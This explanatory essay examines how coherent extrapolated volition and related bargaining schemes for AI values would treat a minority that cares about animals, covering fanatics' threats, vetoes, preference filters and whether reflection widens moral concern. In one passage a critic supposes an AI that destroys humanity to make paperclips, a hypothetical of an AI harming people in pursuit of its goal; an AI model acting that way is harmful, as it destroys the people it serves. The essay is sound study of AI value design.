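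| Badness of Hell, compared with the goodness of Heaven | Value of the lottery to the 99% | Most they would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 times | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 times | −0.01 | Everything |

Yudkowsky had expected the parliament to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting them, so a small group strongly opposed to it could prevail. But one cruel person could prevent this. Suppose the ten supporters value protecting the animals at 1 and keeping present conditions at 0, and one of the other ninety wants to torture the animals, which the ten value at −100. With a 10% chance of protection and a 1% chance of torture, the ten's expected value is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. They would give up protection entirely, and even accept conditions somewhat worse than today's, to get that person to change his vote.

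### Is the danger realistic?

In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one reader objected that fanatics are rare and have few votes. Rarity does help, because if only one person in a million is a fanatic, Hell has to be about a million times as bad as Heaven is good before the others would give up everything. Whether anything could be that bad is disputed. The same reader suspected that minds designed for well-being, unlike evolved animals, would be able to suffer only about as much as they could enjoy life. Cederborg thinks it very safe to assume that a clever AI could think of something far worse than any given punishment. Nobody has evidence about the limits of designed minds, and a fanatic would not ask for minds designed for well-being.

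The reader also guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after enough reflection. Cederborg replied that the extra influence would then go to whoever was still most determined to hurt others. That is true of the voting rule, but those people might want only mild harm, and then they could not extract much. The reader's objection would succeed completely only if reflection removed everyone's wish to harm others.

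Another reader pointed out that a deal has to be better for each party than what it could get without one, and a powerful majority might rather crush a handful of fanatics than make concessions to them. Bargaining between governments would probably go this way, but a majority that can ignore fanatics can also ignore the ten people who care about animals.

Cederborg thinks nobody is now likely to build this version, because the flaw is known. He is more worried that it went unnoticed for years, since other proposals may have flaws that are harder to see.

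### Why a few executed threats could matter so much

If every threat worked, the people who care would lose resources but the animals would not be harmed. Some threats will probably fail because the target refuses or doubts that the other side is serious, and whoever made the threat may then carry it out to be believed next time. Forethought argues that even a small number of threats carried out could destroy most of the value of a future in which groups with different values bargain.

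Suppose 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats and 99% into good things. If each unit spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and little is lost. If it does 50 times as much harm, the total is 0.49, and if it does 100 times as much, the total is slightly negative. Someone might accept the higher figures because they think suffering matters more than happiness, or that terrible suffering takes fewer resources to produce than great happiness. People who care about animals mainly because animals suffer may be especially likely to think suffering matters more.

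Other moral views limit how good the future can be. Suppose the limit is 100 units, and a rich civilisation has a million units of resources and spends 0.1% of them on executed threats. If we subtract the harm before applying the limit, 999,000 − 1,000 is still far above 100, so the future is as good as it can be. If we add up goods and bads separately and limit only the goods, the total is 100 − 1,000 = −900. If we also limit the bads to 100, the total is zero. Forethought concludes that since we don't know which view is right, preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it takes a lot of resources.

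### Changing what happens if talks fail

Little has been published on remedies. Forethought says there is very little public writing about threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely. It also says that it has not looked into the problem deeply itself.

An obvious remedy is to fix the disagreement point in advance, so that no party can make it worse for another. Alice's d would then be 0 and she would get half. This also limits what the hostile person in a hundred, who wants only harm, can extract from the others. If the fallback is that nothing happens, rather than a lottery, then under the Nash solution each of the other ninety-nine loses 1% of what they could have had, instead of all of it. The solution still includes some cruelty, because every party must gain from it, even one who gains only when others suffer. If the victims are animals and only the ten mind,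 each of the ten loses about 9%.

Bargaining theory can't determine the fallback, so someone would still have to choose it and enforce it against any party strong enough to do well without a deal.

A stricter version allows only options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. Cederborg argues that among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did would make someone worse off, so no options would be left. That may be too strong, since people who despise each other often find deals that suit both. But one person who would rather have no AI than an AI that spared his enemies would be enough to leave no options. In the hundred-person example, any one of the ninety could block the rule that protects the animals.

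Dropping the lottery from the parliament would also remove the fanatics' advantage. But a united majority of 51% could then do anything it liked to the other 49%, even if it only mildly wanted to. In ordinary politics, such a majority might hold back for fear of civil war, and Cederborg points out that a powerful AI could remove that risk.

Adding up people's values can give one person too much influence if the system first rescales everyone's ratings to have the same variance, a measure of spread. Cederborg imagines someone who gives one outcome the highest possible rating and all others the lowest. Rescaling widens the gap between those two ratings. If there are 10,000 possible outcomes and other people's ratings are spread evenly, this person outweighs about 29 other people. An AI with vastly more options could end up obeying him against the wishes of billions, whatever he wanted.

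### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg suggests filtering preferences about other people. The AI would count a preference about someone else only if it amounted to concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics could no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so nobody would have to offer them a lesser one. The filter resembles Harsanyi's early proposal to leave out sadism and malice when adding up preferences.

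The filter requires a judgement about what counts as concern. A fanatic might say that pain will save the victim's soul, though few other people would accept that as concern for the victim. Excluding anyone's preferences could also make it harder to agree on what the AI should do. The reader who thought fanatics were rare saw this as the general drawback of exclusion, but considered fanatics too unpopular for it to matter much.

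The filter is less useful to animals. Cederborg's rule protects the individuals whose values the AI combines, which in CEV means humans. It does not exclude a wish to torment hens, because that wish is not about Steve, even if it would distress him. The rule could be extended to hens, but a hen can't approve anything, and it is unclear whether a preference for eggs from caged hens is about hens or only about food. If it is about hens, the filter excludes much of what the ninety want.

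Filtering out hostile preferences would not stop Alice either, because she has none. She is indifferent to animals and wants only Bob's resources. A designer would probably need both filtering, to deal with sincere cruelty, and a fixed fallback, to deal with cruelty used as a tactic.

### Refusing to pay

If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she gains nothing by threatening him. ASPCApro's *Why Equine Organizations Should Avoid Kill Pen Bail-Outs* advises rescue groups not to pay for horses that traders advertise as bound for slaughter, because the money supports the slaughter trade. If nobody pays, the advertised horse may die. Refusing to pay helps the horses whom traders would otherwise buy in future, but donors never see those horses.

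Refusing to pay also works only if nearly everyone does it. Suppose a trader makes $600 on each horse that somebody bails out and loses $50 on each of the others. The scheme makes money as long as more than one horse in thirteen is bailed out, so a few soft-hearted donors could keep it going even if the rescue groups firmly refused. The people who care most will find refusing hardest. Commitment is also dangerous when both sides use it. If Alice has bound herself to carry out the threat and Bob has bound himself not to pay, the animals suffer and neither Alice nor Bob gains.

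In 2018, the researcher Tobias Baumann suggested a way to make failed threats harmless. An AI acting for Bob could be built to care about some arbitrary, victimless event as much as it cares about suffering. Alice would then do just as well by threatening to cause that event, and nobody would be hurt if she carried out the threat. However, Bob's AI might still give in to her, and the method would work only if Alice believed that the AI really cared about the substitute.

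### Making threats illegal

Extortion is already a crime in most countries, but the harm threatened against an animal is usually legal. Where owners may send their horses to slaughter, a trader who says he will send a horse there unless someone buys it may be breaking no law, as long as he doesn't lie about the horse. Courts would have to decide when announcing a lawful act counts as a threat, which is the baseline dispute again. Banning the harm itself would avoid that question, but the ten who care about animals would have to win a vote that they lose 90 to 10.

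Forethought doubts that legal systems will reliably prevent such threats, even in a much more advanced society, because it isn't obvious that all the groups would agree to a law against them or obey it. Those who expect to benefit from threats would have a reason to oppose the law. Enforcing it might also require closely monitoring anyone with enough computing power to create digital minds that suffer, and whoever did the monitoring would be well placed to make threats of their own.

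## How coherent extrapolated volition treats a committed minority

The imaginary parliament that fanatics could exploit is a later addition to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In Yudkowsky's original proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI would act only where enough people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A minority's influence then depends on what counts as agreement and on whether the minority wants the AI to do something or to refrain from it.

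### From one person's wishes to everyone's

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not really help him. His *volition* is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B. For harder questions, the AI would work out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further alongside other people. If he wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes to be free of hatred, his volition does not include killing Steve. The AI also has to model how people would influence one another, because nobody forms values alone.

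Extrapolated wishes can be unclear, so the AI measures three things about each of them.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | Chance events decide whether someone ends up caring about fish |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | Someone would be annoyed to get a banana and annoyed not to get one |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today | A meat-eater's extrapolated self cares about insects for reasons he can't follow now |

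*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement to counter it. It grows when more people agree or care more, and shrinks when more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. The AI acts only on goals on which volitions cohere. In a later account, Yudkowsky says that it should save people from being destroyed by a hostile AI, which nearly everyone would want, but leave their choice of pizza toppings to them. If the AI found no coherent wishes, it should shut down safely instead of forcing an answer.

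### Stopping and steering

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also says that countering coherence should be easier than creating it, and that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing about a specific one.

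He uses cheesecake to explain the difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same reasoning, the AI would not create planets of contented insects, but it might stop people from wiping insects out.

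In the hundred-person example, suppose someone proposes a new farm that would make food cheaper. Each of the ninety would gain 1 unit, and each of the ten supporters would lose 12, or 5 if they care less. Someone else proposes using common resources for a sanctuary. Each of the ninety would lose 1 unit, and each supporter would gain 12 or 5. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so assume that the AI adds up everyone's stakes and gives objections triple weight.

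| Proposal | Stake of each supporter | For | Against, counted three times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New farm | 12 | 90 | 360 | Blocked |
| New farm | 5 | 90 | 150 | Blocked |
| Sanctuary | 12 | 120 | 270 | Blocked |
| Sanctuary | 5 | 50 | 270 | Blocked |

Without the extra weight on objections, the farm would go ahead when its supporters have 5 units at stake, and the sanctuary would go ahead when its supporters have 12. Any multiplier above 1.8 gives the results in the table. The ten can therefore stop the AI from causing new suffering, but they can't make it spend anything on animals. In the Nash bargain that started from nothing, ten people with linear preferences directed 59% of the resources.

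The ten would also find it easier to unite against a cruel farm than to agree on how to design a sanctuary. They could still build a sanctuary with their own money if the AI leaves them free to.

### Whether leaving cages alone counts as acting

A ban on existing cages is harder to classify. If it counts as a new policy, the ninety are objecting to it, and it fails 120 to 270 even when the supporters gain 12 units each. If the AI instead treats the cages as something that will continue unless it steps in, the supporters are the ones objecting. They then win 360 to 90, even though the people, the hens and the strength of everyone's concern are the same. If the supporters care less, they still win 150 to 90.

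The 2004 text leans towards making a ban on factory farms difficult. It says that avoiding a narrow range of possible futures takes less agreement than avoiding a wide one. Almost every future that continues from the present contains factory farms, so a ban would exclude a very wide range. A future in which an AI tortures digital minds is much more specific and should be easier to rule out.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to discover in advance which existing practices would come to horrify people: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the things that people may one day regard as they now regard slavery. This would help caged animals if most people would eventually be horrified, which is a separate dispute. He also lets the majority of extrapolated people decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

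Muddle, or self-contradiction in what people want, might help the ten supporters of the ban. Many Americans disapprove of cages but buy eggs from caged hens anyway. If the AI treated the ninety opponents as self-contradictory and cut the weight of their objection to a third, the ban would pass by 120 to 90 when each supporter gains 12. But these shoppers may not be muddled, since it can make sense to buy cheap eggs and still vote for a ban.

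An AI that left farms alone while changing everything else would still affect farmed animals. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to give "emergency first aid to human civilization" and leave the rest to them. An AI that cured diseases and made people richer would probably increase the demand for meat, and so the number of caged animals. Moret counts the suffering that such an AI allows as well as the suffering it causes.

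Technology might remove most of the conflict. Commenters on Tomasik's *CEV*, a 2013 critique by an essayist who prioritizes reducing suffering, pointed out that most people value hamburgers and not the suffering behind them, and that a sufficiently capable AI could supply hamburgers without it. The ninety would then have little reason to object to a ban. A few might still want to eat meat from real animals or keep farming them, and their objections would count three times.

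### People who want nature left alone

The extra weight on objections protects every determined minority, including people who oppose what the cosmopolitan minority wants. Wild animals suffer from hunger, parasites and predators, and some people who care about animals would like an AI to reduce that suffering. Others want nature free from human interference.

Suppose ten people in a group of a hundred want the AI to rid wild animals of parasites, and each would gain 12 units if it did. Ten others want nature left as it is and would each lose 5 units, and the remaining eighty don't mind either way. If losses count three times as much as gains, the total is 120 for and 150 against, so the AI leaves the parasites alone, even though the opponents care less than half as much as the supporters.

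Tomasik did not want such values "to be part of the mix". He noted that hundreds of organisations worked to preserve the environment and basically none to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Some defenders of nature have considered this suffering and accept it. He quoted Ned Hettinger, for whom respect for nature includes respect for "painful killings for the purpose of life support".

A commenter replied that many people oppose intervention because they fear its side effects. If someone removed the predators, herbivores might multiply, strip the vegetation and cause an ecosystem to collapse. An AI that could prevent this would remove their reason for objecting, and extrapolation is supposed to take such facts into account. Tomasik agreed that some people would change their minds, but expected many environmentalists to keep their view. Only people who still objected would keep a veto, and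 nobody knows how many there would be.

The ten supporters could use the same veto to stop people who love nature from stocking another planet with wildlife. Wild animals could also spread by accident. Moret warns that microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft might eventually evolve into animals that suffer. Preventing this would require the AI to act, by sterilising the spacecraft, but that would take little effort and few people would object.

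Tomasik later became more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise. In a note added to his critique, he wrote that cooperation means not getting everything you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

### Rules that a majority can rewrite

The minority's veto may not last, because Yudkowsky made the rules about coherence optional, as something people might choose later. He changed his mind within two days of writing his essay, and declared it "already obsolete" in the text itself. He had confused describing a good world to live in with designing a starting procedure that would ask people what should replace it. If replacing the procedure required very broad agreement, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

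In one thought experiment, only 20% of people turn out to be kind after extrapolation. The rest vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. The rule harms none of the voters except the 20% who care, so it passes. If 10% of people with a clear and strong preference could counter a majority with a weak one, 20% should have been able to block the rule. The majority might also vote to exclude the kind minority from the process.

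Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to prevent it by writing rights into the AI, for much the same reason that he would not write animals in. He expected to get at least three wrong if he listed ten rights. He guessed that the extrapolated people would adopt a bill of rights themselves.

The programmers could still switch the AI off before it took effect. They could appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. A judge with today's values could also be a danger to animals. Just as many people from 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage in 2000, a judge who likes meat might reject a future in which every livestock farm had closed.

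### A check for selfish participants

The later account, on the explainer website Arbital, restores protection for minorities through the parliament. Everyone has some influence over the future, and Yudkowsky argues there that it is fair for people who care about animals to have to use part of theirs to protect them. If the ten do so, the animals may be safe, but the ten will have less say than the ninety about everything else.

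He also considers what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would give themselves rights but allow the creation of artificial people to hurt, and would enjoy their power so much that they outweighed a strongly opposed minority. He suggests a procedure for the people who contribute to building the AI:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
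2. It separately extrapolates the wishes of the contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and these decide only whether to accept or reject the result for everyone.
3. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
5. The contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject this second result.
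6. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors must judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better by rejecting it. He defends the fourth step by arguing that people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can't complain when others exclude them in the same way.

This procedure could protect animals only through another veto. The contributors could reject a future full of tormented digital minds, but they couldn't ask for a sanctuary. They would also have to find the treatment of animals horrible after extrapolation, which is far from certain if they resemble the general public. If the AI shut down, hens already in cages would stay there.

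The filter in the fourth step might achieve little. Suppose ten of the ninety would trample on other humans if they had the power, and the filter removes all their wishes. The ten supporters are still outnumbered by eighty people who treat other humans decently but are indifferent to hens. A filter that also removed indifference to animals would exclude much of what those eighty want, and they could reasonably call the procedure rigged. Yudkowsky's example concerns artificial people, and he doesn't say whether hens count as "others".

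### What later readers mean by CEV

Nobody has turned CEV into an algorithm. Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and the extrapolation process "something complicated". The multiplier of three in the examples could as easily be two or ten, and nobody has specified how to measure the strength of a volition.

Readers have interpreted the unspecified parts of CEV differently. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people want and keep options open elsewhere. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* treats the parliament as the current version. On the first reading, a small group can block new harms. On the second, it can bargain for more but is exposed to the fanatics who want others to suffer.

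Some writers now use "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) for what a single person would want on reflection, as *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) does. A commenter recalled that the original target was humanity as a whole. With one person, there are nobody else's values to combine and no minority to protect, so the outcome for other beings depends on how much that person would care about them.

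The post argues that an efficient process for making meat would not involve a sentient cow, and that if some useful program did turn out to suffer, a tiny amount of concern would be enough to make its owner choose another. If that is right, the weak concern of the ninety could prevent a lot of suffering without any help from the ten. But the argument applies to suffering that is a by-product of something else, and offers much less protection to animals whose suffering comes with something people want for its own sake, such as untouched wilderness. Commenters also objected that some people enjoy cruelty itself.

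## Whether reflection makes concern more inclusive

A committed minority needs a veto, a bargain or a trade only while most people don't share its concern. Many people who favour extrapolation expect more people to share that concern after reflection. Rob Bensinger, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky's, has predicted that extrapolating his own mind would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating everyone's. He reasons that his extrapolated self would probably want everyone else's wishes taken into account, and could arrange that. He also expects his selfish desires to be met almost at once, leaving the rest of the universe's resources for the welfare of other minds. If most people are like him in these ways, the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters.

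### How many people would have to change

Not all of the ninety indifferent people would need to change their minds. Suppose reflection turns some of them into supporters who gain as much from protecting the animals as the original ten do. The number of converts needed depends on the rule:

| Aggregation rule | Supporters gain 12 each | Supporters gain 5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up gains and losses | 0 | 7 |
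| CEV, with objections counted three times | 11 | 28 |
| Majority vote | 41 | 41 |

When supporters gain 5 each, the sum starts at −40. Each convert adds 6 by turning a loss of 1 into a gain of 5, so seven converts are enough to make the sum positive. Reflection could also reduce concern. When supporters gain 12 each, the sum starts at +30, and it would fall to −9 if three of the ten supporters lost their concern.

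The argument that reflection would produce converts has four premises:

1. Some people are indifferent to animals because they are wrong about what animals feel.
2. Others hold beliefs that would commit them to caring about animals if they applied them consistently.
3. Others care a little but put their own interests first, and they would do so less if they were much richer.
4. When moral views have changed on a large scale in the past, concern has usually widened.

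Extrapolation is meant to correct factual mistakes and remove inconsistencies. It might also show what people would want if they had plenty. If the premises are true, extrapolated people would care about more beings than people do now.

### Learning what animals feel

Someone who eats fish because he thinks they feel nothing might stop if he learned that they do. But new knowledge can also end concern. In *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about deferring to an improved version of oneself, Carlsmith (2021) imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot with no conscious experience, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness.

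In the earlier bee example, everyone agreed that a suffering bee would matter as much as a human, but ten people in a hundred put the chance that bees suffer at 50% and the rest put it at 0. A bee's average weight was therefore 0.05. If everyone learned whether bees suffer, that weight would become either 1 or 0. The ten would expect it to rise to 0.5 on average, and the ninety would expect it to fall to 0. So anyone who predicts that knowledge will widen concern for bees is mostly predicting that bees can suffer.

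People may have a lot to learn about insects and digital minds, but they have less to learn about hens, since most people already think hens feel pain. One commenter on Tomasik's critique of CEV doubted that insects were sentient, but said he would believe an AI that understood sentience and told him he was wrong. Tomasik agreed that insects might well feel nothing, but he still worried about them because about a billion billion are alive at any time.

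People can also know a fact without taking it in. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he vividly imagined those lives, he would donate the money. A shopper who vividly imagined life in a cage might likewise stop buying the eggs. But she could also vividly imagine a farmer losing his livelihood, and Carlsmith doubts that the facts alone determine whether vivid imagination is a better guide than detachment.

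### Making beliefs consistent

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that most people's treatment of animals is inconsistent with their other beliefs. Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* gives the example of painful experiments that researchers have done on primates but that nobody would allow on humans with severe cognitive disabilities, even if those humans had the same mental capacities. If such experiments would be wrong on humans because of the suffering they cause, they should be wrong on primates for the same reason.

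A person could remove this inconsistency by becoming as outraged about the primates as about the humans, or by caring less about the humans. Singer's supporters and most other people find the second option unacceptable, but consistency alone doesn't rule it out. Someone who thinks that belonging to the human species matters in itself could also deny that there is any inconsistency.

Carlsmith gives a similar example about charity. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't determine which one to give up. Giovanni would give up the third and keep buying suits, while someone else might give up the second and donate.

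Tomasik thinks that some disagreements would remain no matter how much people thought about them. For example, some people still find abortion wrong after long reflection, while others who have thought just as carefully find it acceptable. He describes people's values as a "thousand random shards of intuition" left by evolution and experience, and fears that a small change in how the AI combined them could drastically change the result. He also worried about people who want to spread life through the universe regardless of how much it suffers. In his original critique, he thought CEV might be worse than an AI that destroyed humanity to make paperclips, since a universe of paperclips might contain less suffering. Few people would go that far, and Tomasik gives suffering far more weight against happiness than most people do.

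One reply to Tomasik was that abhorrent values would either disappear under extrapolation or lose to other values. A wish to see sinful children tortured, for instance, would lose to the children's wish not to be tortured. This seems right for cruelty to people, whose own wishes count. Under indirect counting, though, a hen's own wishes are not weighed against the shopper's. Another commenter complained that defenders of CEV can answer any objection by saying that people would want something else if they were wiser, but seldom give a reason to think so.

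### When people have more than they need

Bensinger's second reason relies on abundance. Suppose someone's utility is ln(c) + 0.001 × a, where c is what she spends on herself and a is what she spends on others, both measured in ordinary yearly incomes. An extra unit spent on herself adds about 1/c, and an extra unit spent on others always adds 0.001. She therefore spends her first 1,000 incomes on herself and the rest on others. She gives away nothing if she has 100 incomes and 99.9% if she has a million, although her concern for others is the same in both cases.

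Forethought thinks this is a good argument that a larger share of resources will go to altruistic causes in the future, but not that most will. Some selfish wants can never be fully satisfied, as the bargaining examples showed. Within rich countries today, richer people don't seem to give away a larger share of their money, and may give a smaller one. In another essay, Carlsmith calls the idea that selfish wants will be fully satisfied a convenient empirical hypothesis.

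Even if people did become generous, animals might get nothing. Suppose the same woman values each unit spent on turning empty planets into wilderness at 0.001 and each unit spent on preventing animal suffering at 0.0009. With a million incomes, she spends 999,000 on wilderness and nothing on preventing suffering, because a unit spent on wilderness is always worth slightly more to her. The wilderness might even add to the suffering. If each extra unit spent on a cause were worth less to her than the one before, she would spend some of the money on animals too.

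Generous people might also come to own a larger share of the world's wealth without persuading anyone. Someone who cares as much about people in a thousand years as about herself has a reason to invest instead of spending, so her wealth grows faster than other people's. She might also have more children, who may share her values. Forethought points out that a patient person could just as easily be selfish or have misguided ideals, and that if people make the most important decisions soon, patient investors may not have time to become much richer than others.

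### What past moral change shows

Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, given women the vote and extended civil rights. Opinion data from many countries, collected by the World Values Survey, show that people's values tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as their countries industrialise and then move towards knowledge-based work. If education and reflection caused these changes, more of both might extend people's concern to hens and digital minds.

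Forethought agrees that attitudes have improved on many issues, but thinks this is weak evidence of where reflection leads. People judge past changes by present values, so the past will always seem to have moved in the right direction. The changes may also have had causes other than reflection. Liberal values might have spread because countries that held them industrialised early and won major wars, because those values suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely, but outside pressure started the change.

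The case from history is weakest for animals. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, even though people had become much richer and better educated. Forethought points out that the people who gained from past moral change campaigned for it themselves, and one reason may be that animals can't do this.

Some groups, however, have gained protection without campaigning for it themselves. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and young children gained protection from factory work without organising strikes. Adults who cared about others campaigned for them, as the cosmopolitan minority does now. But many later cruelty laws exempt standard farming practices. Concern for animals has spread furthest where it requires the least sacrifice, as one would expect if self-interest limits it more than ignorance does.

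### Why small differences might grow

Reflection could also drive people apart. Forethought compares it to two people walking from the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles they may not be. Even a one-degree difference in direction would put them about 2.8 kilometres apart by then. People now agree that health is good and cruelty is bad, but they have done very little moral reflection, so their agreement may not last.

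This comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If there are moral facts that good reasoning can discover, people might converge on them. Forethought thinks this would make shared moral beliefs more likely, but that people might not act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong always gives people some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to find out what is wrong. Otherwise, everyone could come to believe that caging hens is wrong and still buy the eggs.

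If there are no moral facts, each person can only reflect by their own standards, and different standards leave open many questions, which Forethought calls "free parameters". Even two people who decided that only happiness and suffering matter would have to agree on which experiences are best, and which brains or machines produce them most efficiently.

Carlsmith thinks such differences could matter enormously once people have great power. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care mainly about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, including most of those about farm animals. But if each controlled a galaxy, the classical utilitarian might fill it with blissful minds and the negative utilitarian might leave it empty. Carlsmith calls the expectation that most humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended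 empirical hypothesis".

These arguments mostly concern agreement about the best possible future, which is much harder to reach than agreement that hens shouldn't suffer for slightly cheaper eggs. People who disagree about which minds should fill a galaxy could still all come to dislike cages. Carlsmith similarly doubts that any plausible improved version of himself would want to torture cats, however much those versions disagreed about other things. Agreement is therefore more likely on caged hens than on wild animals and digital minds, where people would also have to decide which beings should exist and what counts as a good life for them.

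### Choosing how people reflect

An AI that extrapolated people's values would need instructions about how they should reflect. Different instructions could give different results even for the same person:

| Choice | How it could widen concern | How it could narrow concern |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting alone or together | The ten supporters persuade some of the ninety | The ten give way to the majority |
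| How far to go | People correct false beliefs about fish | People reach values that have little to do with conscious beings |
| Which advisers | An adviser raises beings the person had never thought about | The person picks an adviser who already agrees with them |
| Whether to revise starting commitments | Someone drops the belief that only humans matter | Someone drops a commitment to animals |

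People have practical reasons to share the moral views of those around them, since they can lose friends, jobs and business partners over unusual ones. Reflecting alone would remove that pressure, but then the ninety people who don't care about non-humans would never hear the case from the ten who do. Yudkowsky's proposal instead has people grow up further together. Carlsmith discusses a version in which many copies of one person argue, vote and make bets with each other. Somebody would have to choose the copies' voting rules, so the problem of combining different views would come up again within a single person.

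How far someone reflects also matters. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and he can't explain to anyone with a human brain why it is good. Asked whether the patterns are conscious, he says that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith would have to decide whether to trust him or to create a world of happy puppies instead. Someone who stopped reflecting after correcting a few mistakes about animals might never face that choice and would still favor the world of puppies.

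In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no false statements or logical errors turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it would call its effect brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him the truth. Whether his concern for everyone else, including animals, survives extrapolation could therefore depend on whether the extrapolation includes reading the novel.

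Forethought expects people to choose AI advisers much as politicians choose human ones, favoring those who share their outlook and can help them act on it. Advisers with different training and personalities could also lead two similar people to very different views. Some people might accept reflection only if it left certain beliefs alone, such as a religious teaching or the belief that biological humans matter far more than anything else. A person who protected that last belief might never come to care much about digital minds, however long they reflected.

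Making people reconsider everything wouldn't be neutral either, because they could lose any of their values, including concern for animals. Yudkowsky's suggestion that people should be more like the person they wish they were could also strengthen or weaken that concern. It would make a meat-eater kinder if he wishes he were, but a farmer who wishes he didn't feel sorry for his calves would stop feeling sorry for them.

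### Whether people would listen to their reflective selves

Even if extrapolation showed that nearly everyone would care about hens, people today might not accept the result. In Forethought's example, you buy your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that after countless years of moral reflection you would want to spend the money on strangers. Forethought suspects that most people would either reject the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their reflective self unpleasantly alien. Explaining the arguments might not help much, just as it would be hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

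Carlsmith thinks people are entitled to reject what their idealised selves would want. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, because what he would want under other conditions is just another fact that he can respond to as he likes. By the same reasoning, a meat-eater could reject an idealised self who cares about fish.

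An AI that acted on people's extrapolated concern for animals without asking them would impose a view that most of them don't hold. Yudkowsky objected to writing animals in directly for the same reason. An AI that asked first would probably get answers close to today's. It could let people reflect for as long as they wanted and then ask again, but those who chose to reflect might be the ones who already cared about animals.

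Developers might also never build an AI that extrapolates anyone's values. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal welfare, was fairly confident a decade ago that researchers would use something like CEV and that it would include concern for all sentient beings. He now says he doesn't know what to think, because companies instead train models to follow lists of values, and he can't tell how such a model would weigh an animal's suffering against people's wish to eat meat.

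Dickens still puts the chance that something like CEV would be good for animals at 80%, compared with 50% for current methods. He gives a 30% chance to futures in which people have time to solve the problem properly and 15% to futures in which current methods turn out to work. If AI is aligned with human values, the chance that it is good for animals is then (30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / 45%, or 70%. These are rough personal estimates. His confidence fell mostly because of what companies are building, much less because of doubts about where reflection would lead.

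### Teaching students about meat

Nobody can run an extrapolation, but researchers have measured what happens when people think about animals a little more than usual. The best evidence comes from university classes. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, could watch an eleven-minute video with factory farm footage, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes.

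All three researchers expected the students to become more critical of meat. Cokelet and Singer also expected them to buy less of it, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in their purchases because his earlier research suggested that professional ethicists behave no better than other people.

| | Meat ethics groups | Charity groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
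| Meals containing meat before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Meals containing meat after the class | 45% | 52% |

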